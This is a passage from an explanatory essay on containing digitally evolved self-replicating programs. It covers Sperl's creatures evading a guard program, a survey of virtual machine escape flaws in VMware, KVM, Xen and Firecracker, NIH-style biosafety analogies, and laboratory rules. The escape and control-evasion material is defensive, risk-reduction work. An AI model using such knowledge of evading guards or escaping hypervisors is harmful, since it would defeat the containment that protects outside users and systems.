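Sperl ran the evolving programs directly on Windows XP. They copied themselves within one folder, and several guard programs kept the computer usable. For example, one ended programs stuck in a loop, and another ended three-quarters of the programs whenever more than 350 were running.

In the first long run, Sperl found that all the files were identical after some hundred generations, because a mutation had disabled the programs' ability to mutate. Mutations often produced broken offspring, so a lineage without them left more working descendants and took over. The identical programs were easier to recognize but could still copy themselves just as well. To keep the population evolving, Sperl added a guard that found and deleted some of the identical copies.

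Sperl (2011), in *Imitation of Life*, describes a later experiment in which a mutation allowed some descendants to largely evade that guard about 7.5 hours into a 12-hour run. Sperl did not analyze the cause, which would have required working out what the mutated code did.

Sperl took this as a sign that artificial organisms can get past controls very fast. One unexplained event is weak evidence for that, and a weakness in the guard may explain it just as well as a new ability in the programs. The event does fit what Ofria saw in Avida, where organisms evolved to pass the test used to decide which of them to kill. A program that the guard failed to delete would immediately leave more offspring, so selection could favor evading the guard.

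The guard was also poorly placed to enforce anything because it was an ordinary program on the same operating system as the creatures. A hypervisor can limit a guest's memory, disk space and processor time from outside. A creature that disabled every program in the guest would still face those limits and would have to get through the hypervisor to change them. Laboratories may want guards inside the guest to manage an experiment, but they shouldn't rely on them for containment.

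### The record of escapes

A virtual machine escape occurs when a program in the guest gains control of something on the host. Security researchers have found many ways to do this. One of the best known uses VENOM, a flaw that the security company CrowdStrike made public in May 2015. The flaw was in the virtual floppy disk controller of QEMU, a program that supplies virtual devices for several hypervisors. The faulty code dated from 2004 and was still there in 2015, when hardly anyone used floppy disks. CrowdStrike knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

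By 2025 attackers were using other escapes. Broadcom, which owns VMware, described three flaws in its advisory *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025), all reported by Microsoft's security researchers. The first let someone with administrator rights in a virtual machine run code in the VMX process, the host program that runs that machine. The second led from this process into the host's kernel on ESXi, VMware's server product. The third leaked the process's memory. Broadcom had information suggesting that attackers had already exploited all three. It listed no workaround, so customers had to install the patches, and CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-005* (2025) recommended doing so as soon as possible. Many evidently didn't, because criminals were using the second flaw in ransomware attacks about 11 months later, according to Security Affairs' *CVE-2025-22225 in VMware ESXi now used in active ransomware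 attacks*.

In 2026 researchers disclosed serious flaws in KVM, Xen and VMware, three widely used hypervisors. The first of the two KVM flaws, known as Januscape, had been in the code since 2010. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* reports that it worked on both Intel and AMD processors. Most virtual machines never use the faulty code, but nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another) brings it back into use. One security specialist told SC Media that the code had received little review because the feature is optional.

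The second KVM flaw also involved nested virtualization, but only on AMD processors. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes how researchers at Terra Security tested it from their own virtual machine on DigitalOcean, a cloud provider. They read about 127 gigabytes of the server's memory, which on a shared server can include other customers' data. On their own server, they also changed the host kernel's memory. A programmer introduced the error in 2022 while fixing another security flaw.

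Xen's flaw was in an operation that copies data between virtual machines. Each virtual machine specifies which parts of its memory others may use, and Xen checks these permissions before copying. To save time, Xen reused the results of earlier checks, sometimes when it should have checked again. As a result, one virtual machine could read and write the memory of all the others, including the one that manages them (The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026)). Anthropic found the flaw with its AI model Claude. A cautious laboratory might well have chosen Qubes, a desktop operating system that separates programs into different Xen virtual machines for security, but the flaw affected every supported release.

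Another escape, PwnEscape, used a flaw in the host kernel rather than in the hypervisor. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* traces the flaw to the kernel's networking code, which handles packets from guests. The researcher Paulos Yibelo used it to break out of Firecracker, Amazon's program for running very small virtual machines, and gain full control of the host. Yibelo had run Firecracker without its "jailer", a component that restricts what the program may do on the host, and AWS said its main services were not affected. The research relied heavily on an OpenAI model, which cost less than $700 to use.

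Because searches are this cheap, the number of disclosures in 2026 probably reflects how hard people were looking more than a decline in the quality of hypervisors. The flaws in Xen and KVM already existed in the years when nobody had reported them.

People developed all of these escapes, sometimes with help from an AI model, and they knew what they were trying to reach. No evolved creature is known to have escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. Escaping by blind mutation would be as difficult here as through a faulty interpreter. But a native creature that escaped would have less left to evolve than a Tierran one, because the host could run its genome unchanged.

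### Why virtual devices keep failing

A program on the host emulates the disk or network adapter that a program in the guest uses. The guest's operating system writes a command, an address and a length where a real device would read them. The hypervisor passes this request to the host program, which reads it, fetches the data from the guest's memory, carries out the real operation and reports the result.

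This program interprets the device's commands and reads input that the guest controls, so it can have the same kinds of faults as Tierra's interpreter. For example, an oversized network packet could overflow the space reserved for it, much as the Internet Worm's message did. The program may also have to imitate features that hardly any guest uses, because some old operating system might rely on them.

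VMware's recent advisories describe flaws in several such devices. An alert from NHS Digital (2025), which handles technology for England's health service, lists four flaws from July 2025, each in a different virtual device or communication channel, including the network adapter. Three of them could allow code to run on the host. A year later, another flaw appeared in the same adapter, and Broadcom called it a virtual machine escape (The Hacker News' *Three Critical VMware Flaws Allow Auth Bypass, Code Execution, and VM Escape* (2026)). SC Media's *Broadcom patches critical VMware Workstation and Fusion VM escape vulnerabilities* covers two more in VMware's desktop products, in the network adapter and in the component for shared folders. PCQuest's *VMware’s 23 security flaws reveal the cost of centralised infrastructure* (2026) reports a November 2026 flaw in the USB controller. VMware's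 *VMSA-2024-0006* had earlier described flaws in virtual USB controllers.

An isolated experiment has no use for most of these devices:

| Virtual device | Flaws disclosed | Does an isolated experiment need it? | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network adapter | July 2025, July 2026, September 2026 | No | NHS Digital, The Hacker News, SC Media |
| Shared folders | March 2025, September 2026 | No | Broadcom, SC Media |
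| USB controller | March 2024, November 2026 | Usually not | VMware, PCQuest |
| Messaging between guest and host | March 2025, July 2025 | No | Broadcom, NHS Digital |
| Disk controller | July 2025 | Usually, though a simpler type may do | NHS Digital |

Removing a device from a virtual machine can protect against flaws in it that nobody has found yet. The network adapter flaw of July 2026 affected only virtual machines that used that adapter, according to IT-Administrator's *Kritische Lücken in VMware vCenter und ESXi*, a German report. A guest with no network adapter was safe before anyone knew the flaw existed, and its creatures also had no network to use. In 2024 VMware suggested removing USB controllers as a possible workaround, but warned that this might be infeasible for customers with many virtual machines and might interfere with console access. A laboratory with three virtual machines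 can remove the controllers in a few minutes.

Some devices are not easy to remove. Broadcom offered a patch but no workaround for the messaging flaw of March 2025.

A hypervisor with fewer virtual devices has fewer places for faults, but it can still have them. Firecracker leaves out nearly everything that a typical PC contains, yet AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* describes a flaw in the code through which its guests communicate with their virtual devices. Someone with full rights in the guest could crash Firecracker and, under further conditions, might be able to run code on the host. AWS said that none of its services were affected.

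### What patching and dedicated hardware achieve

Patching removes the flaws that somebody has found and fixed. It was the only known remedy for the Xen flaw. But the advisory provided no patch for the vulnerable versions 4.6 to 4.16, so a laboratory that had kept one of them for consistent results would have had to upgrade (The Hacker News). Patches can also take time to arrive. According to iTnews, two large Linux distributors were still working on fixes for PwnEscape at the end of October, about two weeks after its disclosure.

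A patch's urgency depends on who or what might exploit the flaw. Publication makes a flaw far more dangerous when the attacker is human, because people can read about it. A creature that evolves by blind mutation can't, so a published flaw is no easier for it to find than an unknown one. Patching known flaws may reduce the risk from such a creature only slightly, since flaws like Januscape can go unnoticed for 16 years. Switching off a feature protects against both known and unknown flaws in it. For example, turning off nested virtualization would have closed the AMD hole before it was discovered, and an experiment that doesn't use the feature loses nothing. Patching is much more important if a language model writes the creatures' code, because the model may have learned about published flaws in training.

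A laboratory should also run its creatures under an ordinary account inside the guest. The VMware escapes required administrator's rights in the virtual machine, and the KVM flaw on AMD processors required the equivalent on Linux. A creature in an ordinary account would have to take over the guest's operating system before it could use one of these flaws.

Some products also confine the program that imitates the devices. On VMware's desktop products, the USB flaw of November 2026 could let an intruder compromise the whole computer, but on its server product the intruder remained inside a sandbox around the VMX process (PCQuest). This gives a laboratory that can choose between them a good reason to prefer the server product, although the flaws of March 2025 included a way out of the sandbox.

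Dedicated hardware limits what an escaped creature can reach. A creature that gets through the hypervisor on a rented cloud server may reach other customers' virtual machines and a fast internet connection, whereas a computer that runs only the experiment gives it nothing else to infect. Terra's researchers took this precaution and tried changing the host's memory only on a server with no other customers (The Hacker News). An old PC is enough for many experiments and, if it has no network connection, protects outsiders even against undiscovered flaws.

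An office computer should not serve as the host, even outside working hours. An escaped creature could leave copies on the host's drive, and copies in native machine code could run the next morning, when the owner reconnects the computer to the network.

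## Combining the barriers and setting rules for a laboratory

A laboratory can combine barriers, for example by running an interpreter on a computer with no network connection and purging the drive afterwards. Biologists have combined barriers for nearly 50 years under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that funds medical research. The current version (NIH, 2024) divides the containment of genetically altered organisms into standard laboratory practices, physical barriers and biological barriers.

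### Physical containment

The guidelines define four levels of physical containment. At level 1, people work on open benches in a room that isn't separated from the rest of the building. A level 4 laboratory is a separate building or a sealed zone, where staff shower every time they leave and filters clean the exhaust air. Staff decontaminate equipment and waste before removing them. Living specimens leave in a sealed container inside a second sealed container, which passes through a disinfectant tank or a similar chamber.

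An air gap is the closest equivalent in computing, and purging a drive corresponds to decontaminating equipment. The biologists' safeguards rely less on people's memory. Level 4 waste leaves through a sterilizer with two doors, and the outer door can't open until the cycle has finished. Nothing comparable stops a technician from plugging in a network cable before purging the drive. A computer laboratory could get some of the same protection by removing the network card and having someone outside the project keep it until the purge is complete.

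### Biological containment

Biological containment resembles a virtual instruction set because it uses organisms that can't live or spread outside the laboratory. In a typical experiment, a biologist adds DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own. NIH calls the plasmid the vector and the bacterium the host, and assesses them together. The aim is to minimize the chance that the vector survives in its host outside the laboratory or passes into other hosts.

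If we treat the genome as the vector and the interpreter as the host, both kinds have counterparts in Tierra. A creature that reaches someone else's copy of Tierra survives in its usual host, while one that somebody translates into native code has moved to a new host.

The guidelines set two levels of biological containment for bacteria. Host-Vector 1 is the moderate level, and its standard example is a laboratory strain of *E. coli* with plasmids that can't transfer themselves between cells. Host-Vector 2 requires laboratory tests that imitate natural conditions. For *E. coli* with a plasmid, no more than one host cell in 100 million may preserve the added DNA, either by surviving or by passing it on.

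The limit applies to each cell, so in a liter of dense bacterial culture, which can contain a trillion cells, up to 10,000 could survive without breaking it. If a soup of native-code creatures produced ten million offspring a day and one in 100 million could replicate outside, one that could do so would appear about every ten days. Biological containment at this level therefore still needs physical barriers.

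NIH lets laboratories partly substitute one kind of containment for the other. An experiment that requires physical level 4 and Host-Vector 1 may use level 3 equipment if the biologists switch to a Host-Vector 2 system, but the building and working practices must stay at level 4. By the same logic, a well-tested interpreter could justify using a cheaper computer, but staff would still have to handle disks carefully.

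Tierra's creatures are easier to contain than bacteria in one respect. If a bacterial strain depends on a nutrient that only the laboratory supplies, a mutation may remove the dependence, so applicants for Host-Vector 2 certification have to measure how stable such traits are. Mutation can't remove a Tierran creature's dependence on an interpreter, because it only changes numbers that the physical processor never executes. But the interpreter might already be on somebody else's computer, just as the nutrient might turn up in nature.

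### Testing whether creatures could survive outside

A laboratory could adapt the Host-Vector 2 test to digital organisms. To imitate natural conditions, it would use an ordinary operating system without the interpreter, inside an isolated virtual machine. The laboratory would run each evolved genome there as native code and count how many make a working copy of themselves. If 300 million randomly chosen genomes produced no copies, the laboratory could be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 100 million. At 1,000 genomes a second, the test would take three and a half days.

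Tierran genomes would almost certainly pass, so for them the money is better spent looking for faults in the interpreter. Ordinary native creatures would fail at once. The test would be most useful for native creatures that a programmer had made dependent on the laboratory, for instance by having them request memory through a command that only the laboratory's modified operating system accepts. Mutation might remove that dependence, and the test would show how often it does.

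A test can also fail to reflect conditions outside the laboratory. Under an older version of the rules, *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, the same limit of one in 100 million applies, and NIH may ask for experiments in which animals or people swallow the bacteria, to check predictions from glassware tests. A digital test should likewise include several common operating systems, not just the one the laboratory uses.

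NIH certification does not extend to modified hosts or vectors. After a minor change, the investigator may only have to show that the containment traits still work, but a substantial change requires the full set of tests. This would be a good rule for interpreters as well, because Ray's group kept adding features to Tierra, and the new code failed as soon as mutants ran it.

### The Foresight guidelines

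In 1999 and 2000, engineers who hoped to build microscopic self-copying machines wrote their own guidelines for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. Freitas and Merkle helped to draft them and reprint them in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). The first development principle is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." For software, that environment is other people's computers. Tierra's creatures satisfy the principle on computers without Tierra installed, but native creatures usually violate it.

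Other parts of the guidelines don't suit experiments on evolution. They discourage evolution in self-copying manufacturing systems. They also recommend error-free copying and encrypting a machine's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it, which would prevent a digital organism from evolving.

The guidelines also suggest two built-in safety mechanisms, a dependence on artificial "vitamins" that don't exist in nature and a termination date. The machines would need the vitamins much as the native creatures would need their modified operating system. In software, the host system should enforce the termination date, because creatures can lose a self-destruct routine, as Askenazi found in Tierra.

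Machines could also be designed to replicate only while they receive a broadcast signal, so that losing the signal stops replication. Shoch and Hupp's worm at Xerox instead kept running until it received a special stop packet, so it would have carried on if the network had been too congested to deliver the packet. A laboratory could build the Foresight arrangement, in which a lost signal stops replication, into its interpreter, which would pause all the creatures unless it received a signal from a supervising computer every minute.

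### Independent and shared failures

Combining barriers can greatly reduce the risk, but only if they fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has three barriers and each fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail in the same run with probability 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million.

Now suppose that in one run out of 1,000, a person carries a creature past all three barriers at once. The total risk is

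0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

or about one in 1,000. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 63 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if the barriers could only fail independently.

In this example, making each barrier ten times as reliable would barely change the total chance of escape, which would still be about one in 1,000. Preventing nine out of ten cases of somebody carrying a creature out would reduce it to about one in 10,000. Locking up USB sticks may therefore reduce the risk more than adding a fourth layer of software.

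One person can easily defeat several barriers. A student who wants to continue an experiment at home might copy the whole Tierra folder to a laptop. The copy crosses the air gap, the later purge doesn't erase it, and the folder includes the interpreter that the creatures need to run.

Software barriers can share a weakness too. A restricted user account and a container both depend on the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw may defeat both. If two barriers each fail in one run out of 100, independently of each other, they fail together in one run out of 10,000. If the second fails half the time when the first has failed, they fail together in one run out of 200. An air gap and an interpreter make a better pair, because the air gap usually fails through human carelessness and the interpreter through programming errors.

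A laboratory can count how often each barrier fails while the others hold, since escapes with a one-in-a-million risk are too rare to measure directly. Biologists may soon have to report such failures. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy to replace the current guidelines. In laboratories at levels 3 and 4, the policy would require reports of equipment failures that could have caused a release, even if the backup systems worked. Institutions could also report near misses confidentially to a new data center, and NIH would not use these reports for enforcement unless an infection or a release had occurred.

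A digital laboratory can keep a simpler log. It would record failures even when nothing escaped, such as an unapproved USB drive found in the isolated room or an interpreter crash caused by a bad memory access. Three such entries in 200 runs are weak evidence of the failure rate, but they're better than an assumed figure of one in 100. The log should also record the cause of each failure, because two barriers that keep failing for the same reason are not independent.

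### How researchers have handled live viruses and worms

Virus and worm researchers have more practical experience with containment than people who breed digital organisms. The programs they study already run on ordinary computers, so their research rules are most useful for native creatures.

#### Cohen's experiments

Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, thought of an experiment with a self-copying program on November 3, 1983. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) says the program took eight hours to write for a Unix computer that other people were using. He got permission within a week and hid the virus in a new program that displayed files graphically, which he then announced on the system's bulletin board.

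Cohen carried out every infection manually, so the virus could not spread by itself. He added traces that would reveal any spread, restricted access to the infection process, and kept the attack code in separately encrypted pieces so that nobody else could use it. The virus only reported what it had done. After the experiments, Cohen disinfected the files.

In each of five trials, the virus gained full rights over the computer in under an hour, and in one of them it took less than five minutes. The administrators then banned all further security experiments on the machine. The ban also stopped a plan to add traces that could have helped them detect viruses.

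In July 1984, Cohen tested another virus on a Univac 1108 computer with a security system designed to keep secret files from unauthorized users. This time he had the machine to himself, with one system disk, one terminal, one printer and accounts created for the experiment. The virus infected one file at a time, which made its progress easy to follow. Cohen spent 26 hours on the computer after several months of negotiation.

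The second set of precautions, in 1984, was much safer because there were no other users to harm. In 1983, manual infection and encryption protected the users only if Cohen made no mistakes. Manual infection would also be useless for an evolution experiment, in which creatures have to copy themselves thousands of times without anyone's approval, but a dedicated machine allows this.

Spafford reports that, as of 1994, all known mainframe viruses were experimental and came from academics working in controlled environments. This suggests that careful researchers can work with viruses without starting outbreaks, although Spafford thinks that the mainframes' built-in restrictions and their users' greater technical knowledge also helped prevent them.

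#### Isolated laboratories and controlled connections

Teaching requires stricter isolation because a class has many people who are still learning the rules. When the University of Calgary began a course on writing viruses in 2003, it gave the students a secured laboratory with no connection to outside networks.

Complete isolation hinders research on malware that receives commands over the internet. DETER, a shared testbed for security experiments, used to be disconnected from the internet for tests of real malware, and its operators had to be closely involved. Its developers later proposed stronger containment that would let researchers elsewhere run moderately risky malware with less help from the operators.

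In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues describe running 10,670 malware samples in a Windows virtual machine with a controlled internet connection. Their system redirected spam and infection attempts to decoy computers on the local network, and it limited bandwidth and the number of simultaneous connections so that the malware couldn't flood other computers. They let other traffic through because the malware needed it to receive commands. A separate device monitored the connection for breaches.

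This arrangement blocks known kinds of harm and allows the rest, so it depends on recognizing what is harmful. That is reasonable for familiar malware but less so for evolving organisms, whose traffic may change in ways that no filter was designed to catch. For them, a laboratory should block everything except the few messages that the experiment needs.

Containment can also change the results. Rossow and colleagues saw spam programs stop running when the laboratory redirected their mail to a local server that accepted everything. In an evolution experiment, the creatures would adapt to the containment. If a host deletes every creature that sends more than ten messages a second, selection favors those that send ten or fewer. A report on the experiment must describe the containment so that readers don't mistake an adaptation to the laboratory's rules for a general result.

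Many papers on malware experiments don't describe containment. Rossow and colleagues surveyed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware, and judged that 28 of them needed containment. Of those 28, six (21 percent) met their containment guideline, 20 (71 percent) didn't describe any containment, and two said they had deliberately used none. The share that met the guideline was only slightly higher, at 27 percent, among papers at the leading security conferences.

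The 20 papers may not mention every precaution their authors took, so the survey can't show how many experiments were unsafe. But Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011), in *Practical Containment for Measuring Modern Malware Systems*, also found practice "sorely lacking" and wrote that researchers sometimes ignored containment altogether. If people who handle programs written to cause harm are this casual, a laboratory that breeds apparently harmless organisms needs written rules, and someone to check that they are followed, rather than relying on good habits.

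### Matching the precautions to the experiment

NIH first considers how much disease an organism causes, then what the researchers will do with it. A laboratory working with digital organisms first needs to establish which outside computers could run the genome. It can then ask whether the organisms can send anything over a network, and who or what writes the mutations.

| Experiment | Most likely problem | Precautions worth taking | Usually unnecessary |
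|---|---|---|---|
| Avida in a classroom | A run fills the disk or slows the computer | Ordinary user account, limits on disk space and running time | Air gap, purge |
| Virtual world across the internet | Excessive traffic, faults in the code that handles messages | Fixed list of participants, traffic limits outside the creatures' control, automatic stop | Purging volunteers' computers |
| Evolution in native code | Somebody carries out a working copy | Dedicated offline computer, virtual machine with few devices, log of transfers, purge | Shielding the room against radio |

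In a classroom that uses Avida, the students' computers can stay connected to the network, because Avida's organisms can't use it and can't run without Avida. The teacher should download the program from its official source and run it without administrator rights. Organisms that a student takes home are no more dangerous there than at school. A class that modifies Avida's interpreter should run the new version with memory checks on, since a mistake could damage the student's own files.

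**A virtual world across the internet.** This kind of world can't be air-gapped. Network Tierra's record suggests the developers should worry more about traffic than about creatures escaping. They can begin on a private network, limit messages from the start, then add outside sites one at a time and measure the traffic at each. Participating computers should accept messages only from others on a fixed list and check a digital signature on each message, so a stranger can't join by sending a false address. Every site needs a named person who can shut down the local copy without asking permission.

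Experiments that evolve native code justify nearly all the barriers, because a single copied file may be enough for an escape. Two people should approve each transfer of files out of the room. The second person needn't be an expert, since much of the benefit comes from making it harder to copy a folder on impulse.

If the language model that writes the mutations runs on a company's servers, as many do, the computer that requests code from it can't be air-gapped. The laboratory can instead run a freely downloadable model on the isolated machine, or collect the hosted model's suggestions on a separate computer and carry them in on write-once discs. The second method is slow, and it works poorly if the results of each generation have to go back to the model.

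For the initial assessment, NIH advises biologists to assume that any borrowed piece of DNA will work as it did in its original organism. The same assumption is sensible for borrowed code. If a genome contains a routine for opening network connections, the laboratory should assume that it works, even if nobody has seen a creature use it.

A laboratory working with native code also needs an emergency plan that specifies who disconnects the computers and who informs the university's network staff. The plan should also require the laboratory to keep encrypted samples of the creatures until the experiment is over, so that outside experts can analyze them if copies escape. Since escaped creatures may have evolved, samples from several points in the run are better than the ancestor alone.

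### The cost of too much precaution

Precautions use time and money that could go into research. Suppose a technician paid $50 an hour needs two hours to purge and reinstall a classroom laptop, so that 30 laptops cost $3,000. If purging them after an Avida class lowered the chance of an escape by one in a billion, it would be worth doing only if an escape caused more than $3 trillion in damage. Purging a single computer that had run native creatures would cost $100. If that lowered the chance by one in 1,000, it would be worth doing for any escape that caused more than $100,000 in damage. These probabilities are invented, but the two cases differ so much that rough estimates are enough.

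Excessive rules can also make a laboratory less safe. If approval to export a harmless text file takes two weeks, people will find a quicker way, probably a USB stick. Once they are used to ignoring the rule for harmless files, they may ignore it for native code as well.

Cohen argues that bans on virus experiments stop only legitimate work, because people who intend harm won't obey them. His argument is persuasive for the tests he planned next on several other kinds of computer, which administrators turned down after months of negotiation. They even refused to let him analyze activity logs with private details removed. The argument is less persuasive for the Unix computer he used in 1983. The administrators there had just watched a student's program take over a computer that other people depended on. They had good reason to refuse more tests on that machine, though they could have offered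 him a different one.

Biologists relaxed their rules as they gained experience. Freitas and Merkle quote the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought the Foresight guidelines might be "a bit too cautious" but pointed out that people could loosen them later, as they had with the rules for altered DNA.

NIH's draft policy would continue in this direction for low-risk work, but would also extend the rules to more kinds of hazard. According to a comparison published by NIH (2026), a full biosafety committee must currently review experiments that need approval, and the draft would let one member or a small group approve several lower-risk kinds. Local committees could also lower the containment for moderately dangerous agents without NIH's permission, which they now need. The public could comment until October 19, 2026, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page says the draft will replace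 the existing guidelines once it is final.

A university could divide digital evolution in much the same way. A teacher could approve an unmodified copy of Avida without paperwork. A colleague from outside the project would have to review a new interpreter or a networked experiment. Native code would go to a small committee that includes someone from the network staff, who would have to deal with any escape. The committee should start with strict rules and relax them only after it has logged how the barriers perform, because nobody can reliably recall a native creature once people have started copying it.
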